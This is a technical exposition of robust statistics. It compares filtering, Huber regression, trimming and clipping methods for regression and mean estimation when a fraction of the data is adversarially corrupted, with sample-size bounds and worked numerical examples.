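The original theorem for Sever in linear regression requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ for d = 400 and ε = 0.05. The size of this bound is due more to the proof than to the algorithm. To bound the gradients' variance at every w, the proof controls the average of (v·x)⁴ over the clean sample in all directions v at once. Even after the longest inputs are discarded, a single value of (v·x)⁴ can be of order d²/ε. The proof therefore requires the fraction of sample points on either side of every hyperplane to match the population to within ε/d², and matching to within a takes about d/a² samples.

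A better proof could lower this number, but not below order d² if one good set has to work for every w. For example, if a clean input x₁ has length 20 and w lies one unit from β in the direction of x₁, then, ignoring noise, the point's gradient has length 20 × 20 = 400. In a sample of 8,000 points, it adds 400²/8,000 = 20 to the variance in that direction, while the other clean points together add about 3. Deleting the point solves the problem for this w, but every other clean point causes the same problem for some other w.

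Robust gradient descent avoids the difficulty because it filters again at each step, so the good set may change with w. Diakonikolas and colleagues had pointed out that this method needs weaker assumptions than Sever. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues let the good set vary with w to prove that order d/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, as for mean estimation under a covariance bound. With this many samples, for every w there is a subset that omits at most a 5ε fraction of the points and whose gradients have the required mean and variance. The error is of order κσ√ε. As in mean estimation, a sample size of smaller order would leave too much sampling error.

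At each step, their algorithm looks for capped weights wᵢ that minimise the top eigenvalue of Σᵢ wᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ, summed over the points i. This problem is convex because the matrix measures the gradients' spread around zero instead of around their weighted mean. Measuring from zero doesn't change the order of the bound for the clean gradients, because their mean has length at most ‖w − β‖ and their variance bound is already of order ‖w − β‖² + σ².

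The running time is about κnd/ε⁶. Jambulapati and colleagues removed the factor 1/ε⁶ by using the entropy-based scores of Dong, Hopkins and Li. They also replaced gradient descent with accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum and reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, or from about 100 to 10 when κ = 100. The sample size, the error and the condition on √ε·κ stay the same.

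If the inputs and the noise are sub-Gaussian and Σ = I, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues lower the error with one extra step. They first compute an estimate w with an error of order σ√ε, then use fresh data to estimate the mean of x(y − x·w), which equals β − w. Because w is close to β, the covariance of these vectors is nearly σ²I. As in mean estimation with a known covariance, outliers can then add only a little variance without being detected. Adding the estimated mean to w reduces the error to order σε log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.01 is 0.046σ instead of 0.1σ. This step needs about d/ε² samples, as mean estimation does for sub-Gaussian data.

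## Filtering the inputs, and the cost of an unknown covariance

A gradient filter must run again whenever the guess w changes, because the gradients depend on w. Pensia and colleagues filter the inputs, which do not depend on w, so one run is enough. A classical robust regression on the remaining points then estimates β. The method works best when the analyst knows the inputs' covariance. Otherwise, the fast algorithms lose accuracy as the condition number κ grows, and lower bounds from 2026 suggest that much of this loss is unavoidable unless the number of samples is far larger than d.

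### The Huber loss

The main choice for the second stage is Huber regression, which replaces the squared error with the Huber loss. For a residual r = y − x·w, the loss is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ γ, and γ|r| − γ²/2 if |r| > γ.

Small residuals count as in least squares, but beyond the chosen level γ the loss grows only linearly. Its derivative is the residual clipped to the range from −γ to γ. The fitted w is the point where

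Σ clip(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0.

Each term's gradient with respect to w lies along xᵢ and has norm at most γ‖xᵢ‖. The loss is convex, so standard methods can find the minimum.

The cap works well if the adversary can change only the responses. In the earlier regression example, the adversary does the most harm along a direction v by changing the responses of the 5% of points farthest out along v. These inputs are about 2.3 units out on average, so their pull, averaged over the whole dataset, is at most 0.05 × 2.3γ ≈ 0.12γ, however extreme the false responses are.

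A corrupted input removes this protection, because the cap applies to the residual and not to x. In the earlier attack, β = v and the outliers sit at x = 20v with y = 0. Once their residuals exceed γ, their total pull on the fit is 0.05 × 20γ = γ. The inliers' average distance from zero along v is 0.8, so their total pull is at most 0.95 × 0.8γ = 0.76γ. They can balance the outliers only near w = 0, where the outliers' residuals are small. With γ = 1, the Huber fit has a coefficient of 0.024 along v, slightly worse than the 0.045 from least squares, when the true coefficient is 1.

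### Filtering before fitting

In this attack the inputs have a variance of about 21 along v, compared with 1 for clean inputs. A filter that scores each point by (v·x)² gives every outlier a score of 400 and the average inlier a score of 1. It removes all 2,000 outliers and about 95 inliers, and Huber regression on the rest recovers β up to a sampling error of about 0.1. The scores measure distance from zero, the inputs' known mean. The regression uses only the points that the filter keeps, not its estimate of the mean.

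For Huber regression, a set is good if every large subset has variance between two positive constants in every direction. The filter enforces the upper limit, which restricts how hard the outliers can pull on w. The lower limit is needed because once a point's residual reaches γ, its pull stops growing as w moves further from β, so only points with smaller residuals can bring w back. This limit follows from the fourth-moment condition on the clean inputs, which prevents a small fraction of them from accounting for most of the variance.

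Some outliers will survive the filter, and the stopping threshold determines how far they can shift the fit. If the filter stops when the variance is at most 2, the adversary can leave 5% of the points 4.6 units out along v, with extreme responses. Their total pull is 0.05 × 4.6γ = 0.23γ, which shifts the fit by about 0.37 if γ = σ = 1. If the analyst knows that the covariance is I and has enough data to stop at 1.15, the outliers can be only 2 units out, and the shift falls to about 0.16. As in mean estimation, knowing the covariance helps because the outliers can then add very little variance without being detected.

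For small ε, Pensia and colleagues prove the following rates, plus a sampling error of order σ√(d/n), with an extra factor of √(log d) in the first and third cases.

| Clean inputs | Order of the error from corruption | Value at ε = 0.01, σ = 1, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance I, bounded k-th moments (k ≥ 4) | σε^(1−1/k) | 0.032 for k = 4 |
| Gaussian, covariance I | σε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |
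| Unknown covariance with eigenvalues between 1/2 and 2 | σ√ε | 0.1 |

The second rate is smaller by a factor of √(log(1/ε)) than the best earlier rate for an efficient algorithm, σε log(1/ε). For inputs with covariance I and independent noise, the method was the first polynomial-time algorithm with nearly optimal dependence on ε, d, n and the failure probability together.

### Noise and tuning

Filtering squared-error gradients requires noise with a finite variance. Filtered Huber regression only requires a γ such that two noise values rarely differ by more than a constant multiple of γ, and γ then replaces σ in the error. Cauchy noise, for example, has infinite variance, but two standard Cauchy values differ by more than 13 only about 10% of the time.

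The noise may also be skewed, which could bias the clipping toward one side. Pensia and colleagues therefore first replace pairs of data points with their differences, as in covariance estimation. This makes the noise symmetric and leaves β unchanged.

In practice nobody knows the right γ in advance. One can first minimise the sum of absolute residuals on the filtered points, which needs no tuning and gives an error on the order of the average noise magnitude E|z|. One can then set γ using a high quantile of the residuals from this rough fit. The proof covers heavy-tailed data without an adversary. With corrupted data, splitting the sample no longer gives two independent halves, so Pensia and colleagues suggest comparing the fits for a grid of γ values instead.

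The method has a further advantage when the inputs are corrupted but the responses still follow y = x·β + z. In a trial, for example, someone might set the wrong dose for 5% of the patients but record the dose each patient actually received. As long as the noise z remains independent of the inputs, the error bound in this case does not contain ε.

### Least trimmed squares as the second stage

Least trimmed squares chooses w and a set of n − m points to minimize the sum of squared residuals over that set, so it ignores the m points that fit worst. The problem is not convex, and the usual algorithm alternates between fitting the model by least squares and correcting the m responses with the largest residuals, treating those residuals as errors in the responses.

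In the attack with inputs at 20v, this algorithm corrects clean points from the start, because the largest residuals at the first fit all belong to clean points. Filtering the inputs first prevents this. If the noise has bounded k-th moments, the error from corruption is then provably of order σε^(1/2−1/k). For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.32σ, ten times the corresponding value for Huber regression. Pensia and colleagues do not know whether the gap comes from the method or from their proof.

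When the inputs have covariance I, the correction step from the previous section can close this gap. The step adds a filtered mean of x(y − x·w) to a rough estimate w. One step lowers the error to order σ√ε, and a second lowers it to σε^(1−1/k) if both the inputs and the noise have bounded k-th moments. Least trimmed squares is fast in practice, so it can also supply the starting point for Huber regression.

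### Algorithms for an unknown covariance

When κ can be large, it is natural to measure the prediction error

√((β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β)),

which is the typical difference between x·β̂ and x·β for a new clean input x. Unlike the Euclidean distance between β̂ and β, it does not change if someone records an input in different units. With unlimited computing time, order d/ε² samples are enough for a prediction error of order σε on Gaussian data, whatever κ is.

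Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, came close to this error in polynomial time. For inputs with covariance I, they filter the vectors x(y − x·w), starting from the least-squares fit. They set aside the points with large residuals before each filtering step and put them back afterwards, because a few clean points with large residuals can dominate the variance. This lets them reuse the same data for every w with only about d/ε² samples. When the covariance Σ is unknown, they estimate it first.

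The table compares the main algorithms for Gaussian inputs and noise, and its entries follow the comparison by Adil and colleagues. Sample sizes and running times omit constants and logarithmic factors, and "small" means below some fixed constant.

| Algorithm | Covariance | Samples | Running time | Prediction error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | I | d/ε² | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | none |
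| The same, after estimating Σ | unknown | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | none |
| Bakshi and Prasad | unknown | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε^(3/4) | none |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | unknown | d/ε | ndκ/ε⁶ | σκ√ε | εκ² small |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, accelerated gradient descent | unknown | d/ε | nd√κ | σκ√ε | εκ² small |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, alternating fits and filters | unknown | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | εκ small |
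| Adil and colleagues | unknown | d/ε⁴ | nd√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | εκ small |

Bakshi and Prasad's larger error reflects weaker assumptions. Their method also covers non-Gaussian data with certifiable fourth moments.

### From κ√ε to √(εκ)

The last two algorithms fit the model, filter the gradients and repeat, much as Sever does. Their smaller error comes from carrying out the whole proof in terms of the prediction error D. Scale the inputs so that their variance lies between 1/κ and 1 in every direction. By the fourth-moment condition, the clean gradients at w have a variance of order at most D² + σ². When the filter stops at a fitted w, the population gradient Σ(w − β) therefore has length at most A√ε(D + σ), for some constant A. Multiplying this gradient by w − β gives

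D² = (w − β)·Σ(w − β) ≤ ‖w − β‖ × A√ε(D + σ).

The Euclidean distance ‖w − β‖ is at most √κ·D, because no direction has a variance below 1/κ. Dividing by D leaves

D ≤ A√(εκ)(D + σ).

For example, if A√(εκ) is 1/4, then D is at most σ/3. The proof for robust gradient descent bounds the gradients' variance using the Euclidean distance instead of D, which loses another factor of √κ.

Jambulapati and colleagues' proof needs order d² samples. For every vector u, some set containing all but a fraction ε² of the sample has to keep the matrix

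average of (x·u)² xxᵀ

below a constant multiple of uᵀΣu in every direction. For a single u, their bound on the probability of failure is about exp(−n/d). But the proof has to cover a grid of exponentially many vectors u, roughly exp(d) of them, so n/d must exceed d.

In May 2026, Adil and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs the same algorithm works with about d/ε⁴ samples. They also fix a second direction v and split it into a part along u and a part perpendicular to u. After rescaling, a Gaussian input's projections onto the two parts are independent, which makes large values of the average far less likely. The probability of failure is then exponentially small in n times a power of ε, without the division by d. The factor 1/ε⁴ comes from another step, which requires that at most a fraction of order ε² of the inputs lie far out along any direction u. Guaranteeing this fraction to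 within ε² for all directions at once takes about d/ε⁴ samples.

### A numerical comparison

For example, 400 coordinates with pairwise correlations of 0.05 have condition number κ = 22. If ε = 0.01, robust gradient descent has no guarantee because √ε·κ is 2.2, but εκ is 0.22, which is small enough if constants are ignored. The table gives the number of samples for 400 dimensions and for 100,000 dimensions with the same κ.

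| Algorithm | Samples, d = 400 | Samples, d = 100,000 | Prediction error, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent | 4 × 10⁴ | 10⁷ | no guarantee |
| Alternating fits and filters, 2021 proof | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁶ | 0.47 |
| The same algorithm, 2026 proof | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | 0.47 |
| Estimating Σ first | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 0.046 |

In 400 dimensions, estimating the covariance first requires fewer samples and gives a tenth of the error. The bound d/ε⁴ is below d²/ε² only if d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 in this case. The result of Adil and colleagues therefore matters mainly for theory. It shows that, for a fixed ε, an error of order σ√(εκ) can be achieved with a number of samples proportional to d rather than d². The proofs give only sufficient conditions, so sample sizes like 10¹³ are also a poor guide to how many samples are needed in practice.

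### Is the dependence on κ necessary?

Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that, for constant κ, efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot achieve an error below order √ε unless some query takes about d² samples to answer. Adil and colleagues extend this to larger κ, showing that when εκ is small, an efficient SQ algorithm needs such a query to guarantee a prediction error below order √(εκ). With fewer than about d² samples, the last two algorithms in the comparison therefore have the best possible order of error among efficient SQ algorithms.

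The clean inputs in their construction have variance 1/κ along a hidden direction v and 1 in all others, and β points along v with length of order √ε·κ. The inputs hardly vary along v, so this large coefficient contributes only about √(εκ) to the responses. The adversary adds outliers so that, among the points with any given response y, the inputs along v have the same first three moments as a standard normal distribution. The average of x is then the same for every y, and an algorithm has to find v from higher moments.

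The bound implies a sample size of about d² divided by √κ and by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε. It is therefore informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d, and it gives no useful limit on the sample size in the numerical case above.

A second result concerns larger κ, where none of the fast algorithms has a guarantee. Once εκ is at least 1 − ε, a fraction ε of outliers can cancel the entire correlation between inputs and responses. Suppose ε = 0.05 and κ = 20, so that the clean inputs have variance 0.05 along v, and let y = 4.47(v·x) without noise. The clean responses have variance 1, and their covariance with v·x is 4.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22. The outliers are Gaussian with mean zero, a variance of 19.05 along v, responses of variance 1 and a covariance of −4.25 between the two. In the combined data, the variance along v is

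0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 19.05 = 1,

and the covariance between v·x and y is

0.95 × 0.224 − 0.05 × 4.25 ≈ 0.

The inputs look standard in every direction and unrelated to y, although y is an exact function of x in 95% of the data. So least squares returns 0, and a filter on the inputs removes nothing.

Higher moments still reveal v in two ways. First, the product y(v·x) varies more than it would if x and y were independent. When the signal dominates the noise, the excess is about 2/(εκ), relative to a baseline of 1. Sampling alone causes differences of order √(d/n) between directions, so the excess is detectable only when n is at least of order dε²κ². Second, the inputs have a heavy tail along v. This tail can be detected without the responses, but finding it efficiently appears to take about ε²d² samples.

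Adil and colleagues prove that tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that includes many spectral methods, fail when n is well below the smaller of these two numbers. They assume ε is well above 1/√d and εκ is above some constant. An efficient algorithm with a tenth of the prediction error of always guessing β̂ = 0 would solve the same testing problem. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 90,000 samples at κ = 60 and 250,000 for any κ of 100 or more, ignoring logarithmic factors.

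This is evidence, but not proof, that the fast algorithms' conditions on ε and κ reflect a real difficulty. The evidence applies even to Huber's weaker adversary, who only adds points. For κ below √d, however, no known efficient algorithm succeeds with dε²κ² samples, so either better algorithms or stronger lower bounds may exist.

### Rescaling the inputs first

With about d² samples, κ stops mattering because the analyst can change the coordinates. If Σ̂ is an accurate estimate of Σ, the rescaled inputs

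x′ = Σ̂^(−1/2)x

have a variance close to 1 in every direction, so their condition number is close to 1. The model keeps its form, since x·β = x′·β′ with β′ = Σ̂^(1/2)β. An algorithm for covariance I can estimate β′, and multiplying the result by Σ̂^(−1/2) gives an estimate of β. The Euclidean error in β′ is nearly the same as the prediction error in the original coordinates, so no factor of κ returns at the end.

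The large sample is necessary only for estimating the covariance. Diakonikolas and colleagues use about d²/ε² inputs without responses to estimate Σ, and about d/ε² complete pairs for the regression. Inputs without responses can be much easier to get. For instance, a hospital may have measurements for many patients but the outcome for only a few.

A rougher estimate of Σ, correct to within a constant factor in every direction, is enough to make κ a constant. The regression error is then of order σ√ε instead of σε log(1/ε). The 2025 covariance algorithm provides such an estimate from ε²d² + d samples, up to small powers of d. For large κ, this sample count nearly matches the low-degree limit of ε²d².

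### Clean inputs and corrupted responses

An unknown covariance is hard because the adversary can use false inputs to hide a direction. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) showed that regression is easier when all the inputs are genuine and have covariance I, but apparently only with unlimited computing time.

In their model, the inputs come from N(0, I). Each response follows the linear model with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise comes from a distribution that the adversary may choose separately for each x. Huber regression without any filter already achieves an error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), up to logarithms. The best possible order is

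σ(√(d/n) + ε/√(log(nε²/d + e))),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The second term goes to zero as n/d grows, even if ε stays fixed, which is impossible when the adversary can corrupt inputs too. The result contradicts a lower bound from 2020, whose proof the paper shows to be wrong.

With one input coordinate, for example, false responses can shift the typical response at a given x by about εσ, which changes the slope by only about εσ/|x|. The estimator therefore discards all points with |x| below some t and minimises the sum of absolute residuals over the rest. Unlike trimming, this keeps the largest inputs, which is safe only because they are genuine. With a million points and ε = 0.1, the recommended t is 2.15, which leaves about 32,000 points and reduces the worst error from corruption from about 0.11σ to 0.055σ. By the formula, halving the error again would take about 10¹⁸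 points.

The estimator relies on the corrupted responses being chosen at random. Only 3.2% of the inputs in the example exceed 2.15, so an adversary who could pick any 10% of the responses after seeing the data could replace every response the estimator uses. Against such an adversary, the error cannot fall below order σε. Against a weaker adversary, whose false noise values may not depend on x, the error can vanish at the rate σ√(d/n) for any fixed ε below 1.

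In high dimensions, the length of x is a poor guide to which points are useful, because nearly all inputs have length close to √d and a long input need not extend far in the direction in which the current fit is wrong. The optimal estimator searches over all directions, which takes exponential time. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an SQ algorithm with error of smaller order than σε needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, and they give a similar bound for low-degree polynomials. No polynomial number of samples would help here, whereas d² samples help when the covariance is unknown. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) shows that information-computation gaps exist even for the weaker adversary, but the known gaps there are at most quadratic in the number of samples.

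## Clipping and trimming as ways to estimate a mean

A filter computes an eigenvector in every round. Clipping is simpler, because it only pulls in the points that are too far from a rough centre and then averages. For single numbers, clipping is as accurate as any method, up to a constant factor. For vectors, its error grows with the dimension, but more slowly than one might expect.

### One dimension

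Suppose the clean values have variance at most σ² and m is a rough centre within σ of their mean. (The median of clean data is always that close.) Clip every value to the interval from m − B to m + B, then average. This causes two kinds of error:

- Replacing one of the n points changes the clipped average by at most 2B/n, so the outliers change it by at most 2εB.
- A clean value at distance t > B from m loses t − B. This is at most t²/(4B), because (t − 2B)² is never negative. The average of t² is at most 2σ², so clipping the clean data shifts their mean by at most σ²/(2B).

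The total, 2εB + σ²/(2B), is smallest at B = σ/(2√ε), where it equals 2σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the interval extends 5 units to each side and the error is at most 0.2, compared with the lower bound of 0.07 for any estimator.

Trimming achieves the same order of error without a value for σ. It discards the highest 2εn values and the lowest 2εn. If an outlier remains, at least εn clean values lie further out on its side. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of the clean data lie more than σ/√ε from the mean, so the remaining outliers are within about that distance. They shift the average by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, which is 0.1σ when ε = 0.01. For the same ε, the adversary and the trimming together remove at most 5% of the clean data, which moves the mean of the rest by at most 0.23σ. The total error is at most about 0.33σ.

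Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analyse a combination of the two methods. They call it a trimmed mean, although it clips. Half of the data determine the clipping levels, which are the quantiles that cut off a fraction

ε′ = 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N

at each end, where N is the size of each half and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The estimate is the average of the other half after clipping to these levels. Since ε′ is at least 8ε, there are too few outliers to push a level beyond the clean data's own quantile for a tail of ε′/2, which is at most σ√(2/ε′) from the mean. The error is at most 10σ√ε′, or about 28σ√ε in a large sample. If the clean data are sub-Gaussian, the quantiles are closer together, and the same estimator achieves an error of order σε√(log(1/ε)) with no change in its settings. It needs an upper bound on ε but not the exact value.

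Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound also uses clipping, but the adversary does it. The adversary lowers every sample above the clean distribution's 1 − ε/2 quantile to that quantile. The result looks like an uncorrupted sample from a clipped distribution with a smaller mean. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, in one dimension, no attack does much more damage than this one.

### Clipping vectors

For vectors, clipping uses a rough centre c and a length R to limit each point's deviation y = x − c. It leaves y unchanged if ‖y‖ is at most R, and otherwise replaces it with Ry/‖y‖, which has the same direction but length R. The estimate is c plus the average of the resulting deviations. Catoni and Giulini (2018), in *Dimension-free PAC-Bayesian bounds for the estimation of the mean*, proposed this estimator for heavy-tailed data without an adversary, but one of their inequalities is enough to analyse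 it under corruption.

As in one dimension, the outliers change the clipped average by at most 2εR. For the clean data, the inequality states that clipping removes at most a fraction ‖y‖/(4R) of a deviation. Along a unit vector u, the bias is therefore at most

E[‖y‖ · |u·y|]/(4R) ≤ √(E‖y‖²) · √(E(u·y)²)/(4R),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If c = μ, the first square root is at most σ√d and the second at most σ, so the bias is at most σ²√d/(4R). A centre within σ of μ raises this bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

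The total error is then at most

2εR + σ²√d/(4R).

The best R is σd^(1/4)/√(8ε), which gives a bound of σ√(2ε) · d^(1/4). Clipping therefore has an error of order σ√ε · d^(1/4), whereas a filter achieves an error of order σ√ε. Sampling error adds to this, but clipping does not increase the sampling error, because clipping never moves two points further apart.

The balance works only if ε√d is at most about 1. For larger ε√d, the formula gives an R well below σ√d, the typical distance of a clean Gaussian point from μ, so nearly every clean point is clipped too. Suppose σ = 1 and c is a distance r from μ. Clipping multiplies the clean deviations by about R/√d, so the clean points pull the estimate towards μ by only rR/√d, while the outliers can push it away by εR. Both effects are proportional to R, so making R smaller does not help. They cancel at r = ε√d, and even repeated clipping around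 each new estimate cannot get closer to μ than that. With a very small R, repeated clipping leads to the geometric median, since every point then pulls with the same strength.

The table compares the two methods for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, with constants and sampling error omitted.

| Dimension | ε√d | Clipping | Filter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
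| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

Clipping is still better than discarding points by their distance alone, which has an error of order σ√(εd) under a covariance bound. Clipping can use an R much smaller than the cutoff for discarding, because a clean point's deviation is mostly perpendicular to any given direction, so shortening it adds little error in that direction.

### Finding the rough centre

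The derivation needs a centre within about σ of μ, which is hard to get in high dimensions. Trimming each coordinate separately gives a total error of order σ√(εd), or 2 in 400 dimensions and 10 in 10,000 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Repeated clipping can improve such a start. If the current centre is a distance r from μ, the bounds above give

new distance ≤ 2εR + √(dσ² + r²) · √(σ² + r²)/(4R).

With d = 400 and R = 20, a starting distance of 2 falls to at most 0.96 after one round and approaches 0.71 with more rounds. With d = 10,000 and R = 100, a starting distance of 10 falls to 4.5 after one round and then approaches 2.7. Most of that 2.7 is the term 2εR = 2, which more rounds do not reduce.

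### A distribution that attains the bias bound

The factor d^(1/4) is not an artefact of the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Take d = 400, σ = 1 and R = 20, with the centre at 0. Three quarters of the clean points are at 0. The other quarter are 40 units away, with a component of 2 along a fixed direction u and the rest in a random direction perpendicular to u. The average squared projection is 0.25 × 2² = 1 along u and 0.25 × (40² − 2²)/399 = 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the covariance bound holds.

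The true mean is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 along u. Clipping halves every distant point, so the clipped average is 0.25. The bias is also 0.25, which equals the bound √d/(4R). An adversary can replace 1% of the points with outliers at least 20 units out in the direction −u, which lowers the clipped average by another 0.2 and raises the error to 0.45.

The same construction works for any R of at least √d/2, with a fraction d/(4R²) of the points at distance 2R. The bias and the outliers then add up to about

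√d/(4R) + εR,

which is never less than √ε · d^(1/4). A smaller R is no remedy. For Gaussian data, it would leave more than half of the distance between the rough centre and μ uncorrected.

### Why length is not enough

In the running example, clipping at 20 leaves every outlier unchanged, whether the adversary puts them all at one spot 20 units out or scatters them in random directions. Putting them at one spot shifts the average by 1, while scattering them hardly moves it. Clipping treats both cases the same because it depends only on each point's length, whereas the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix also depends on how many points share a direction.

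Clipping to a smaller radius does not help. At R = 10, clipping halves the length of each outlier, but also of nearly every inlier. One round of clipping centered at μ would halve the shift, but the analyst does not know μ, and repeated rounds end about 1 unit from it.

Kamath points out that a filter's output, like the Tukey median, is central in every direction, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians are not. A clipping estimator can also have this property if it clips the projections onto every direction instead of the vectors' lengths.

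### Clipping in every direction at once

For each unit vector v, a one-dimensional clipped mean estimates v·μ to within some s of order σ√ε. Suppose these estimates are accurate in all directions at once. Then any point whose projections all agree with them to within s is within 2s of μ, a bound with no factor of d. Such a point exists, since μ itself is one.

A better choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all such points. By Jung's theorem, a set of diameter 2s in d dimensions fits in a ball of radius s√(2d/(d + 1)), which is less than 1.42s. According to *Beyond Catoni* (2023), no estimator can avoid this factor in the error from corruption, even with unlimited data.

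With a finite sample, it is harder to estimate the mean accurately in all directions at once. In 400 dimensions, each clean Gaussian point has a projection of about 20 onto the direction in which it lies, although the standard deviation in that direction is 1. The clipping levels must allow for such directions.

Catoni and Giulini (2017), in *Dimension-free PAC-Bayesian bounds for matrices, vectors, and linear least squares regression*, deal with this by smoothing. They replace hard clipping with the function

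ψ(t) = t − t³/6 for |t| ≤ √2,

which stays constant at ±2√2/3 ≈ ±0.94 beyond that range. To estimate the projection of the mean onto a direction θ, they average ψ(λ θ′·x)/λ over the data and over random vectors θ′ drawn from a Gaussian distribution around θ. The smoothing makes the estimates for nearby directions similar, so the proof covers all directions without treating each one separately. For clean data with a total second moment of at most T and a second moment of at most V in every direction, all the estimates are simultaneously within

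√(T/n) + √(2V log(1/δ)/n)

of the true projections, with probability at least 1 − δ. With T = 400, V = 1, n = 40,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.1 + 0.026, and projections longer than about 54 are clipped to 36. A vector that agrees with all the estimates to this accuracy has at most twice this error. There is an explicit formula for a single direction, but the vector has to fit infinitely many of them.

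Lugosi and Mendelson extend their one-dimensional estimator to corrupted data in high dimensions by widening the clipping interval. They again split the sample into halves of N points, but now use ε′ = max(10ε, 2560 log(2/δ)/N). The steps are:

1. For every unit vector v, find the values that cut off the lowest and highest fraction ε′/2 of the projections in the first half.
2. Extend this interval by an amount Q at both ends, clip the projections of the second half to it, and average them. Call the result U(v).
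3. Keep only the points x for which v·x is within 2ε′Q of U(v) in every direction v.
4. Among the powers of two, choose the smallest Q for which some point satisfies this condition for Q and for all larger values, and return such a point.

The right Q is of the order of σ/√ε′ or √(tr(Σ)/N)/ε′, whichever is larger. In no direction do more than a fraction ε′/8 of the clean points then lie more than about Q out on either side. Multiplying Q by ε′ gives the error, which is of the best possible order under a covariance bound:

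√(tr(Σ)/n) + σ√(log(1/δ)/n) + σ√ε.

If the clean data are sub-Gaussian, a modified version of the proof lowers the last term to σε√(log(1/ε)).

The published constants are too large for practical use. For δ = 10⁻⁶, each half needs more than 37,000 points before ε′ falls below 1. The search over directions is a more serious problem because, according to Oliveira and colleagues, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

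### Clipping as a proof tool

Clipping in every direction is still useful for proving that filters work. Oliveira and colleagues' version of the certificate clips the deviations from μ at a level B. An analyst could not compute these clipped values, because they depend on the unknown mean and cover infinitely many directions. But they appear only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't need them.

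The same idea shows that the weights a filter looks for exist. As in the certificate, B is of order σ/√ε, so few clean points lie beyond B in any direction. These points and the outliers together number at most k, where k is slightly more than εn.

If we delete the k points with the largest squared deviations from μ in one direction, the average squared deviation of the remaining points is at most the average over all points after the deviations are clipped at B. The clean points contribute about σ² to this clipped average, and the outliers contribute at most εB², which is also of order σ². Deleting k points is therefore enough to bring the variance in that direction down to order σ².

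However, each direction may require different deletions, and the filter needs one weighting that works for all directions. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such a weighting exists. The theorem is applied to a game in which one player picks a capped weighting, the other picks a direction or a weighted mixture of directions, and the outcome is the average squared deviation. The previous step, extended to mixtures, shows that for every choice by the second player, the first has a weighting that makes the outcome small. By the theorem, some single weighting then makes the outcome small for every choice by the second player, so the weighted variance is small in all directions.

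Clipping also lets the proof avoid higher-moment assumptions and the log d factor. The clipped squares are at most B², so a single distant clean point cannot dominate their average the way it can dominate an ordinary sample covariance. The same argument works for every p ≥ 2, and the proof can use a smaller B if the clean data have more than two bounded moments. For a p-th moment bound of σᵖ, B is of order σ/ε^(1/p), and the bias from clipping is at most σᵖ/B^(p−1), which is of order σε^(1−1/p).

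### When clipping is the better choice

Clipping by length works well on heavy-tailed data without an adversary, because distant points are then rare and nothing aligns them in one direction. In the earlier example, one point out of 40,000 lies 4 million units out and moves the plain average by 100. Clipping at R = 1,000 around the mean reduces that shift to 0.025, and the bias is at most 0.005 in 400 dimensions.

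For suitable R, Catoni and Giulini prove that the error is at most

√(4T/n) + √(2.4V log(1/δ)/n)

plus terms that shrink faster as n grows, where T now bounds the total variance and V the variance in any direction. This requires slightly more than two finite moments. If only the variance is finite, another term of order √(T log(1/δ)/n) remains, in which the failure probability multiplies the total variance. They accept this loss in exchange for an estimator that is very easy to compute.

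A high dimension can even help when there is no adversary. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, first estimate a centre by a coordinate-wise median of means on a small part of the sample. They then replace the t points farthest from this centre with the centre itself, where t depends on the failure probability but not on n. The average of the modified sample has an error of at most (1 + o(1))√(tr(Σ)/n), which is optimal even in the constant factor, and the procedure takes linear time.

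When the effective rank is large, the error of an average of many bounded random vectors has a nearly constant length. For Gaussian data with an effective rank of 10,000, lowering the failure probability to 10⁻⁶ adds only about 5% to √(tr(Σ)/n). Lee and Valiant prove a similar concentration result for all bounded distributions. For an error within a constant factor of the optimum at δ = 0.01, their theorem requires an effective rank of at least about 100 million and more than 10 billion samples, though they did not try to optimise these constants. The theorem also assumes that all the samples are clean. An adversary could place outliers at an ordinary distance, where they would not be among the t farthest points.

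Clipping is also adequate when there are very few outliers. Its error from corruption, σ√ε · d^(1/4), is below the sampling error, σ√(d/n), when the number of outliers, εn, is less than √d. A filter's error from corruption stays below the sampling error for up to about d outliers. Ignoring constants, these limits are 20 and 400 outliers in 400 dimensions, and 100 and 10,000 outliers in 10,000 dimensions.

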